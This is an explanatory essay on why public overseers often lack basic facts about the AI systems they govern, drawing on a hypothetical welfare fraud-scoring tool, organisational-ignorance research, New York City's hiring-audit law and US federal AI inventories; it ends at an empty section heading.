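# How oversight institutions come not to know about the AI systems they govern

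## What must an AI overseer know, and in what ways can it fail to?

AI oversight is the supervision of how other organisations build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The institutions with a duty to carry it out are called oversight bodies, or overseers, and include ministries, regulators, auditors and courts. An overseen body is any organisation they supervise, such as a welfare agency that scores claims, a police force that matches faces, or a company that trains models to sell. The systems include statistical models that give each person a score, language models that draft assessments, and agents that carry out a series of decisions by themselves. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that, with all of these systems, the people who run them can use secrecy to avoid answering for their choices.

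An overseer needs facts about a system to judge it, but often lacks basic ones, such as whether the system is running. A fact is a blind spot when the overseer needs it, someone could find it out, and it regularly fails to reach the overseer. The failure has to be regular because every institution occasionally loses information, but a recurring gap needs an explanation.

A ministry "knows" a fact, roughly speaking, if an official who could act on it knows it or could find it out by asking a colleague.

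### Who the overseers are

The overseers closest to an AI system are managers inside the agency that uses it. A central ministry sits above them and sets policy and budgets for many agencies. Regulators and inspectorates enforce a particular body of rules from outside, for instance on data protection or policing. Auditors examine how public bodies spend money and what the spending achieves, while ombudsmen take up complaints from individuals. Legislatures question ministers. Courts rule on the cases that people bring, so they depend on someone knowing enough to sue.

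These bodies have unequal powers. Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a sequence in which an official informs the overseer, the overseer asks questions, and the overseer then passes judgement, which may have consequences. The later steps depend on the information the official supplies. Bovens also points out that ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose a failing but cannot force anyone to correct it. That is left to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. A fact may therefore have to pass through three or four institutions before anything changes. Overseers also need different facts, and a file that satisfies a spending auditor may be of little use to a judge.

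The division of labour in overseeing AI is still unsettled. In the United States, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes audit units inside each agency, backed by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (the audit office of Congress), with central review of the most important systems. Local governments have limited capacity and often rely on informal, inconsistent checks, according to *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026).

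### Five facts about one system

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and buys a fraud-scoring tool from a software company. The tool scores each claim from 0 to 100, and any claim that scores 80 or more goes to an investigator.

An overseer first needs to know that the tool exists. The overseer may not find out if the agency bought the tool as one feature of a larger case-management package, because the contract, budget and minutes might not mention "artificial intelligence".

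An overseer must also know what the agency uses the system for. Suppose an agency bought software that scores claims so that it could pick some out for a second look, but after a few months staff begin to suspend payments as soon as a score passes 80. The software has not changed, but it now helps decide whether people can pay their rent, and different legal duties may apply.

The settings matter as much as the software. They include the threshold of 80, the records used to calculate the score and how the tool treats missing records. If the supplier lowers the threshold to 70 in a routine update, the number of people under investigation might double. A regulator that approved the tool at 80 would then have approved a version the agency no longer runs.

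Suppose that 2,000 of the year's 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the tool flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Then one flag in five is right, half of the fraud goes undetected, and 4,000 of the 98,000 honest claimants (about 4%) face an investigation. The supplier could still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, because the tool sorts 95,000 claims correctly, although a tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

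The 4% is an average, which can hide differences between groups. Suppose 10,000 of the honest claimants moved home during the year, and the tool flagged 1,600 of them, or 16%. Among the other 88,000 it flagged 2,400, which is under 3%. Cofone and Strandburg call the way errors fall across groups an "error profile", and they would treat a gap like this one as a warning sign. In their scheme it would not prove discrimination, but it would shift the burden to the agency to explain the pattern or disclose more. They also argue that publishing error rates neither helps anyone cheat the system nor gives away a trade secret, so these rates are an easy place for an overseer to start, provided someone has counted the errors.

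An overseer must also know what harm the tool has done, which is separate from whether it made an error. A mistaken investigation that ends within a week with an apology is perhaps not much of a harm. A claimant who goes two months without money and loses their tenancy has been seriously harmed, but the agency's database may show only a closed case. Harm is probably the hardest of the five facts to collect, because the people who have the evidence may never learn that a score was involved.

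### Four ways of not knowing

The benefits agency can leave its overseers ignorant in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes nobody has the fact. The agency investigates only the claims that the tool flags, so it never discovers the fraud in the rest. We know that 1,000 cases were missed in the example above only because the example stipulates it; a real agency would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate the number. Cofone and Strandburg liken decision-making systems to what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using them. A disclosure rule can't produce a figure that doesn't exist, so someone has to be required to measure it.

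In other cases, the overseer lacks a fact that someone else has. The supplier's engineers may have seen the 16% rate among people who had moved when they tested the tool before the sale, but the supplier may not have shared the results. The law does not always require companies to share what they learn. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to investigate after an incident but does not specifically require it to report what the investigation found.

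The overseer can also have the information and not act on it. The test results may have reached the ministry in an annex to a contract file that nobody opened, or an official may have read them and left them for the next review. More disclosure would not help, and might make things worse by making the file longer. Records can also outlast the ability to read them. In *The Khipu Problem*, Tallam (2026) names this problem after the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records, many of which survive although the practice of reading them has decayed. An archive might contain every score, software version and staff approval, and a later reviewer might still be unable to work out which of them produced a particular suspension. Tallam's argument is conceptual, but it gives a reason to doubt that keeping every record is enough for an overseer to find out what happened.

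The remaining possibility is that the overseer does not know there is anything to ask. An ombudsman receives forty complaints about late payments and treats each one as slow service, because nothing suggests that a score caused the delays. The closest analysis comes from the study of state secrets. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) separates shallow secrets, where outsiders know that an agency is withholding something, from deep secrets, where they have no idea that there is anything to withhold. Outsiders can challenge a shallow secret, but even vigilant ones can't challenge a deep secret because they don't know to look for it. Pozen's categories cover deliberate concealment, though, and the benefits agency may have concealed nothing. It may never have occurred to anyone to tell the ombudsman. The ombudsman is equally unable to ask about the score in both cases, but the blame and the remedy would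 differ.

Pozen also treats depth as a matter of degree that depends partly on how many people know and who they are. The same is true of these four conditions. A single fact can be in the ministry's files but unread, missing from the regulator's files, and something the legislature has never thought to ask about.

It can be very hard for an outsider to tell which condition they are looking at. The record of a British parliamentary question, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), comes close to the invented example. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (the legal term for traits such as race, sex and disability). Lilian Greenwood answered for the Department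 for Work and Pensions that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The rest of her answer covered counter-fraud staff, savings and the overall level of fraud. She mentioned reviews of claims "at risk of being incorrect" without explaining how the department picks them out. The reply may mean that AI plays no part at all, but it would also be true if a model ranked claims and a member of staff then made the referral. In that case, there is no way to tell from the answer whether the figures Spencer wanted exist.

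### Why an opaque model is a different problem

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) contrasts "black-box" models, whose workings even experts cannot follow, with "glass-box" systems, in which an auditor can read off how much each variable adds to the score. With a black box, the auditor has to test behaviour from outside. For the fraud tool, the auditor could submit pairs of made-up claims that are identical except that one includes a recent change of address, and compare the scores.

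This technical opacity is a property of the model, and it can persist after the agency and the supplier have handed over every document they own. Institutional ignorance depends on who has which facts. Either can occur without the other. The benefits agency might use a simple points table that any clerk could follow, and the ministry might not know the table exists. Or the agency might use an opaque model whose existence, purpose, threshold and error rates it publishes every month.

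An opaque model accounts for little of the ignorance about the five facts. Nobody needs to understand the inside of the fraud tool to know that the agency runs it, what staff do with the scores, where the threshold is, how many honest people it flags or who lost a tenancy. Opacity does hide why one woman's claim scored 83 and not 60, which matters a good deal to her and to a court hearing her appeal, and it makes audits slower and more approximate. But it is a poor excuse for failing to answer the other questions, and Cofone and Strandburg advise against taking that excuse at face value. They add that the decision-maker chose the model, often for a small gain in performance over one that people could inspect. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* puts more weight on the gain, though chiefly for complicated or unstructured material. A table of benefit claims is arguably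 neither, so the case for an opaque model looks weaker there than for matching faces.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that ordinary legal reform, such as mandatory disclosure or access for auditors, can remove the barrier when an operator has chosen to conceal information. But no statute can make a black box understandable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) concludes that the task is to design oversight that works while some opacity remains, which is again a matter of institutions and procedures.

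### How overseers find things out

In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of legislative oversight, which Magazinnik summarises in the lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*. Legislators can run "police patrols", in which they look for problems themselves, or install "fire alarms", which let citizens and interest groups raise complaints. Legislators prefer alarms because they take fewer resources and direct attention to what voters care about, and McCubbins and Schwartz thought this kept the bureaucracy well under control. Their argument assumes that people can tell when something is wrong, but a claimant who does not know about the fraud score can report only that the money is late.

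Inventories, audits and inspections are forms of patrol. An inventory lists the AI systems an agency uses, with prescribed facts about each. It can reveal a system the overseer had never thought to ask about, provided the agency recognises the tool as AI and lists it. An audit compares a system, or the records about it, with some standard, and is the natural way to learn about settings and error rates. Inspectors observe how staff use a system in practice. They are the most likely to notice that staff treat a score of 80 as a verdict, which might not appear in any document.

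Freedom-of-information laws, which let anyone request records from a public body, work best for someone who already suspects something. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that it is difficult to ask for information that one does not know exists. A request can also produce only records that somebody made and kept.

Incident reports are accounts of harm or malfunction sent to a central body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how governments obtain them in several fields. Rules define which events count, some schemes accept anonymous or confidential reports, and American aviation offers limited immunity to people who report voluntarily. For AI, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) found that harms were discovered ad hoc, and only in cases that had attracted wide attention in the press or on social media. It also warned that some groups report less readily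 than others. If the tool does worst for people who have just moved home, but they rarely complain, a count of complaints would make it look fairest for that group.

Whistleblowing, in which an insider passes on what the organisation has not, is the least predictable source of information. Its one advantage over a request or a parliamentary question is that nobody outside has to guess what to ask. The engineer who saw the 16% figure can send it to the regulator without being asked.

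Overseers can lack basic facts about an AI system even when they have many channels for getting them. Four arrangements are the likely main causes. A ministry may leave the choice and checking of fraud tools to local offices or the supplier, and stop collecting the facts itself. Supplier contracts may keep test results and settings from the agency, or forbid it to pass them on. Records law may not require anyone to write down the threshold, or may let the agency delete old scores before a claimant appeals. And the overseer may rely on the body it oversees for its facts, as when a regulator knows about the tool only from the agency's own annual return. All four can leave the overseer uninformed without anyone intending it. Some researchers argue that such gaps persist because they benefit someone (strategic ignorance), while others attribute them to the way large organisations divide up their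 work (structural secrecy).

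## Why would an organisation not know what it could find out?

Structural secrecy takes no intention at all, while strategic ignorance takes a good deal. Many cases fall somewhere between the two.

### Facts that nobody hides

The standard account of structural secrecy is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed to close in the cold, and hot gas escaped. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found damaged seals after earlier flights. The evening before the launch, they argued in a telephone conference that it was too cold to fly. NASA managers disputed their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, and the senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about the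 argument.

Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger launch, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, as many people believed. She found that the way NASA divided up its work had hidden the danger. Each team understood its own component. Every level of review shortened the report it passed up, so a problem that engineers still argued about became one line in a list of acceptable risks. NASA's safety staff depended on the engineers for data. Each time a shuttle came back safely with scorched seals, the damage seemed a little more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

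The same thing could happen at the hypothetical benefits agency with the fraud-scoring tool. An analyst finds that the tool flags 16% of honest claimants who have moved home, and she includes this in a forty-page report. Her manager's two-page summary gives only the 4% average for all honest claimants, and the ministry's quarterly form has a single box for "tool performing as expected". The ministry doesn't see the 16% figure, even though nobody lied or wanted to conceal anything.

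Vaughan's engineers had the data, whereas *Undone Science* (Frickel et al., 2010) describes research that campaigners or local people want but nobody funds or finishes. In one case, residents near refineries and chemical plants used cheap home-made samplers to catch short peaks of air pollution. The official standards concerned averages over longer periods, so regulators could treat the peaks as irrelevant. The standards had determined in advance which measurements were worth making. An AI regulator that asks only for overall accuracy would have the same effect, since no agency would have a reason to count errors among people who had moved. Such gaps are partly intentional, because whoever pays for research chooses the questions, but they can arise without anyone suppressing an answer.

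### People who would rather not ask

Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, write about employees who half suspect a problem and don't pursue it. In their account, people don't ask because it is someone else's job, because the question might damage their careers, or because the organisation has always done things this way, and not asking is easier when colleagues don't ask either. No elite directs this ignorance, and they set aside cases like the tobacco industry, where the leadership pursued ignorance as a policy.

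In this account, cases differ in how strongly someone wants not to know and how hard the fact is to get. Alvesson and his co-authors give the example of the 2008 financial crisis. A junior trader selling complicated housing-related securities may have had no particular wish to stay ignorant, but would have struggled to work out what the products were. A senior partner at the same bank could have found out with modest effort, but may have had a strong motive not to. Training might help the trader but would do little for the partner, who needs the threat of a sanction or a colleague who keeps asking. Where the wish and the difficulty are both weak, a small push can be enough, as when a new school principal started visiting classrooms that the previous one had stayed out of. The paper is conceptual and draws on other people's studies and the authors' own experience of organisations, so it doesn't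 show how common any of this is.

Steve Rayner, an anthropologist, studied what organisations do when the fact turns up anyway. He used the term "uncomfortable knowledge" for facts that an organisation could not admit without disrupting how it works. According to *Strategic Unknowns*, the report of a 2009 workshop at Oxford, he listed four tactics for keeping such knowledge out: denial, dismissal, displacement and decoy. He renamed decoy "diversion" in a 2012 article.

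Suppose the 16% figure reaches a ministry that has already told parliament the fraud tool is fair. Officials could refuse to discuss the figure (denial), or consider it but reject it because the sample was small or the data old (dismissal). They could announce a programme of ethics training, which keeps everyone busy with something else (diversion). Or they could adopt a fairness score for the tool and work hard to improve the score, while people who have moved home go on losing their payments. This is displacement, in which an organisation works on a substitute for the problem instead of the problem itself. Displacement is probably the hardest of the four for an overseer to spot, because the ministry is visibly working on something that looks right.

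### People who find ignorance useful

Linsey McGoey introduced the term strategic ignorance to sociology in 2007, and much of her evidence comes from drug regulation. In an interview with the British magazine New Humanist, she defined it as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. *Strategic unknowns* (McGoey, 2012) describes ignorance as a resource, perhaps the greatest one available to powerful people and to the people under them. It can help someone win funding or authority, or escape blame after a disaster.

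She distinguishes micro-ignorance, meaning single acts of ignoring, from macro-ignorance, the shared blind spots that those acts add up to. In her example, Tony Blair, as British prime minister, pressed the attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. By her account, stopping the inquiry also helped to sustain a general belief that western governments are less corrupt than others. The example is unusually clear because an identifiable person intervened to stop a specific inquiry, whereas most gaps in what an overseer knows involve no such intervention.

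The same gap can have a structural explanation at one time and a strategic one at another. The 16% figure might drop out of a summary by accident in March. If the ministry's lawyers realise in June that the figure would help claimants to sue, and advise officials not to ask for the full report, the ignorance becomes strategic. So why a gap has lasted matters more than how it began.

### What people do when looking is free

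Economists have tested whether people avoid facts that would oblige them to behave better. Most later experiments copy the one in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) sets out that experiment's numbers. One player, the "dictator", chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous second player. In the basic version, option A paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid each $5. Most dictators (74%) gave up a dollar and chose B.

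In another version the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not know what the other player would get. The other player's payments were equally likely to be the same as before ($1 from A and $5 from B) or reversed. The dictator could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Dictators who cared about the other player's payment had good reason to click, since there was an even chance that A was better for both players. Yet 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Among dictators who clicked and learned that A would give the other player only $1, 25% chose it.

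The result has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collected 14 studies that used the game and found that between 16% and 73% of players stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%. The largest analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. In its data, 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters gave people the information.

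The motive is less settled than the behaviour. Vu and colleagues think the pattern fits people looking for an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. Some of the experiments that Grossman and Hua review support this, since players readily click to look when ignorance would no longer give them an excuse. But inattention may account for a sizable part of the rest. Ignorance fell sharply when players had to choose actively whether to look, and fell again when the information appeared unless they declined it. Several experiments, including some in Norway and some with donations, found no effect. Spiekermann suggests, more charitably, that some players sincerely believe fairness requires less of them when they are unsure of the consequences.

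The 40% describes individuals playing a game and can't be read as the share of agencies that avoid testing their software. In the game, one person decides whether to look, makes the choice and keeps the money. At the benefits agency, a contract manager decides whether to commission a test, a caseworker suspends the payment, and the saving goes to the ministry's budget. Perhaps none of them feels the temptation that the dictator felt. Groups could also be more prone to avoiding information than individuals, since Spiekermann argues that a convenient belief is much easier to keep up when all of one's peers share it. Or they could be less prone to it, because an organisation, unlike a lone dictator, may employ auditors and have colleagues who ask awkward questions.

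The games show that avoiding a fact takes neither a conspiracy nor a large stake, since these people did it for a dollar. They also suggest that defaults matter, so a ministry that receives every test result automatically will probably stay better informed than one that has to ask. The games are much less informative about lawsuits and repair bills, which a software company is likely to consider before its self-image.

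### When not testing is the cheaper choice

Suppose the supplier of the fraud tool is deciding whether to test it for unequal error rates. The test costs *c*. The tool has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and repairing it would cost *F*. If the supplier doesn't test, outsiders discover the flaw with probability *q*, which would cost the supplier *L* in damages and lost business. On average, testing costs *c* + *pF* and not testing costs *p* × *q* × *L*.

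Suppose a system has a 30% chance of a flaw, a test costs $0.5m, a repair costs $10m, and the supplier loses $20m if outsiders discover the flaw. The expected cost of testing is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 10 = $3.5m. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a flaw, the expected cost of not testing is 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = $0.6m, so a supplier that considers only its own costs will not test. If outsiders have a 60% chance, not testing costs $3.6m, slightly more than testing, so the supplier will test. The two options cost the same when the chance of discovery is about 58%.

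Most of the $3.5m pays for the repair. Even if the test were free, testing would still cost $3m, five times as much as staying ignorant. Cheaper tests would therefore not change this supplier's decision, because it wants to avoid the obligation that comes with a bad result.

The calculation assumes that a test finds every flaw, that the supplier then repairs it, and that the repair prevents any later loss. It also leaves out harm to the public. If a flaw caused claimants $12m of harm, the expected harm would be 0.3 × $12m = $3.6m, so testing would be worthwhile for society even though the supplier would lose money on it. The calculation also treats the supplier as one person. A manager who expects half of any discoveries to come after she leaves might count the $3.6m as $1.8m, and skip the test even when the company as a whole would gain from it.

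A regulator can change the result by fining the supplier for not testing, whether or not the tool turns out to have a flaw. When the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine has to be more than $2.9m. If the regulator notices every missing test, a fine slightly above $2.9m is enough, but if it notices only one in ten, the fine has to be above $29m. A missing test should be easier to notice than a hidden flaw, because a regulator that knows the tool exists can ask for the test report.

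The fine also gives the supplier a reason to buy a bad test. A cursory test might cost the same $0.5m but find only a fifth of flaws. Repairs would then cost $0.6m on average, and flaws that the test misses and outsiders later discover would cost another $0.48m, for a total of $1.58m. Any expected fine above $0.98m would make the supplier buy the cursory test, and raising the fine further would not make it switch to the thorough one. So the regulator has to check the quality of the tests too.

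### Wilful blindness in law

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat deliberately avoiding a fact as equivalent to knowing it. American lawyers informally call this the "ostrich instruction", and McGoey says it helped to convict the executives of Enron, the energy company.

The US Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate action to avoid learning it. The Court rejected the lower court's looser standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, and held that recklessness and negligence are not enough. In this case, a subsidiary of Global-Tech had bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The subsidiary then asked a lawyer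 to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no problem. The Court decided that the jury could treat the company as having known about the patent.

The supplier of the fraud tool would probably meet neither condition. A 30% chance of a flaw is hardly a high probability, and never getting round to a test is not obviously a deliberate action. The doctrine would fit better if the supplier had a folder of complaints pointing to the flaw and cancelled a test it had already booked.

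Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that better search technology could widen the doctrine of wilful blindness. If a company could have found a fact in its own files with a quick, easy query, choosing not to run it starts to look like deliberate avoidance. This is a proposal for how courts might reason. Perrier also describes the older difficulty of deciding whose knowledge counts as the company's. One legal tradition looks to the people who direct the company, while another can add together what different employees know. Structural secrecy can make wilful blindness harder to prove under the first, because a company may escape liability when an analyst knew about the 16% but the director who signed the contract did not.

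Even a successful doctrine increases the loss from being discovered but not the chance of it. If it doubled the supplier's loss to $40m, not testing would still cost only $1.2m at a 10% chance of discovery. McGoey regards the Enron convictions as fairly isolated because American authorities seldom succeed in prosecuting white-collar crime. A duty to inquire, like the one English judges applied to police use of facial recognition in the Bridges case, is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what the police suspected.

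### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried requiring the test. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to hire or promote people must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants about the tool. The audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. A ratio of 0.8 means that the tool selects one group at 80% of the rate of the group it selects most often. Under a federal rule of thumb, anything lower deserves investigation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

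For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents in October and November 2023. The students searched for up to half an hour per employer, as a determined applicant might. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they confirmed 14 reports and 12 notices.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which under the city's rules means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers who answered the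 researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no published report might have no tool, a tool it considers out of scope, or an audit it prefers not to publish. Outsiders can therefore count the employers who comply but not those who don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The law also gives employers a reason to avoid the audit or keep it to themselves. It requires them to publish the results but sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require them to fix any problems the audit finds, so an employer with a bad result has to give evidence to anyone who might sue. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and argues that a discrimination case can cost much more. The settlement it cites was for $365,000, which is less than the maximum fine, so the argument depends on the fine being unlikely.

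The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the researchers asked about it, though it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) later found 116 public audits from up to early November 2024, which add information about the employers who publish but not about those who don't.

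The overseer knew little more than the students did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that helpline staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Both accounts come from firms that have some reason to make enforcement sound imminent, because they sell compliance services to employers,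 but the accounts agree on the main figures.

All 32 companies had published something. The department had taken them from lists compiled by researchers and civil-liberties campaigners, so even a perfect check would have missed every employer that had published nothing. The department also relied mainly on complaints, but applicants may not know about the tool. *Null Compliance* attributes this reliance to the law, which it says gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

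### Telling strategic from structural ignorance

Almost any gap in what an organisation knows will suit somebody. If researchers may infer motive from benefit, they will find strategic ignorance wherever they look, and no evidence could count against the finding. McGoey concedes to New Humanist that the most successful cases are the ones nobody detects. Van Portfliet and Fanchini (2023) also point out, in *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, that people who are suppressing a fact are unlikely to discuss it in an interview.

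The objection is right that nobody can estimate how common strategic ignorance is from the cases that happened to come to light. It is much weaker against a claim about one organisation, because the two explanations lead to different expectations about what the organisation will do next.

| What an overseer can observe | If the ignorance is strategic | If it is structural |
|---|---|---|
| A test produces a bad result | The organisation cancels further tests or withdraws the report | Testing carries on, though the result may get lost on the way up |
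| Finding out becomes cheap | The organisation still does not look | Somebody looks, once they hear that they can |
| Some facts are missing and others are not | The missing facts are mostly damaging | Good and bad news go missing alike |
| The law protects those who test from being sued over the results | Testing increases | Little changes |
| Someone asks for the fact directly | Delay, a legal threat or a narrower answer | Confusion, and then an answer |

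None of these signs is conclusive alone. A test can stop because the money ran out. Habit can leave a cheap test undone for years, as Alvesson and colleagues would expect. Bad news may disappear because junior staff fear their managers, a motive the organisation's leaders may not share. But an overseer can check for some of these signs by offering a free test or asking for the number, and the response may count against the suspicion. Suppression can also leave physical traces. When one of Van Portfliet and Fanchini's research subjects disliked a draft paper, the subject withdrew consent and sent a legal notice threatening a lawsuit if the paper was published.

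By these standards the evidence against New York's employers is suggestive. The shortage of low ratios and the withdrawn report are what strategic ignorance would produce, and the auditors' stories about unpublished audits also support that explanation. But confusion over an awkwardly written rule could explain much of the failure to publish. The city or the federal government could test the two explanations by promising that nobody could use a published audit against the employer in court. If many more audits then appeared, fear of lawsuits had probably kept employers from publishing them.

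The department's ignorance seems to have more than one cause. Misrouted telephone calls are a clear example of structural secrecy, and the department agreed to fix them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to look for violations beyond those that people complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had found. It said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. The first reason is weak, because a department that waits for complaints, most of which may never arrive, would see no such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The second was plausible at the time. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new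 commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. If it still doesn't look for the silent employers, a lack of resources will be a much less plausible explanation.

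## How much do governments know about the AI they use themselves?

New York's department was trying to learn about software inside private companies. A government should find it easier to learn about its own AI, because it can order its agencies to report what they use. The US government has required this since 2020. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. The agencies compile these AI inventories themselves, and Brookings says some offices are unsure what to report or in how much detail.

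### How an agency compiles its inventory

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules. The memorandum, usually called M-25-21, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who maintains an inventory of the agency's AI uses. The agency must update the inventory at least once a year, submit it to OMB and post a public version. The chief AI officer must also promote AI within the agency, and so has an interest in how the inventory looks. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to compile an inventory.

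Each entry describes a use of AI, so one product can have several entries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include AI in development, in pilots and in full use, including AI inside other software, and anything they have retired since the previous list. Agencies that are unsure whether to list a use should list it. They may keep an entry off the public version for reasons such as the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, but not to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation of the law.

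A use of AI is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. Vought lists 15 categories that he presumes to be high-impact. They include face matching by law enforcement, risk assessments of visa applicants, hiring, and the detection of fraud against government services. The last would cover the hypothetical benefits agency's tool. But as he words it, the presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, and an agency is likely to dispute that its AI does.

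For high-impact uses, an agency must test the AI in advance, assess its likely impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight. It must also offer the people affected a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet these requirements.

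### How a use loses the label

An official who thinks a use is not high-impact, despite the presumption that it is, must give the reasons in writing and notify the chief AI officer. The decision does not need the officer's approval, but the officer can reverse it. Vought's main text has the officer give the document to OMB on request, but a table at the end makes reporting to OMB an annual duty.

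The seven duties then no longer apply. The agency also doesn't have to answer nine inventory questions about testing, monitoring, appeals and other safeguards, because OMB requires answers only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

An agency can also label a use high-impact and waive some of the duties, but that is more work. The chief AI officer must personally approve the waiver based on a written risk assessment of the particular system, tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year. So an agency that mainly wanted to avoid the duties would do best to decide that the use was not high-impact. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them. The Department of Homeland Security has since loosened its own rules as well. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that its chief AI officer can now waive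 any requirement in the department's AI directive, even a ban on a particular use.

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of every decision to remove the label, with the justification. But OMB gave no instructions for publishing these decisions, though it did for waivers. Its list of inventory fields has a multiple-choice question about the label but no space for a reason.

Homeland Security has often removed the high-impact label from its uses of AI. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted the active entries in the department's January 2026 inventory and found 51 high-impact uses, 108 that were not high-impact, and 46 that the department had presumed were high-impact but later determined were not. The department therefore ruled out 46 of 97 possible high-impact uses, nearly half. In most of these cases, it explained that the AI only supported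 a decision. One example is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants for immigration officers. The department says that ELITE produces only addresses and that these are not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects.

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls it a fallacy to avoid the high-impact label by pointing to a human reviewer. M-25-21 partly supports her, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But "principal basis" is a demanding test, and Vought accepts that AI can play a part in a sensitive process without meeting it. The department may well be right about some of the 46. I would not extend that to ELITE without more evidence, because officers may have other reasons for choosing whom to arrest, but the address determines whose home they go to.

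Agencies also apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, gave the label to its tool for scoring job applicants' résumés. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). As a result, two agencies could use similar software to sort applicants, and only one would have to test it.

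### What the inventories left out

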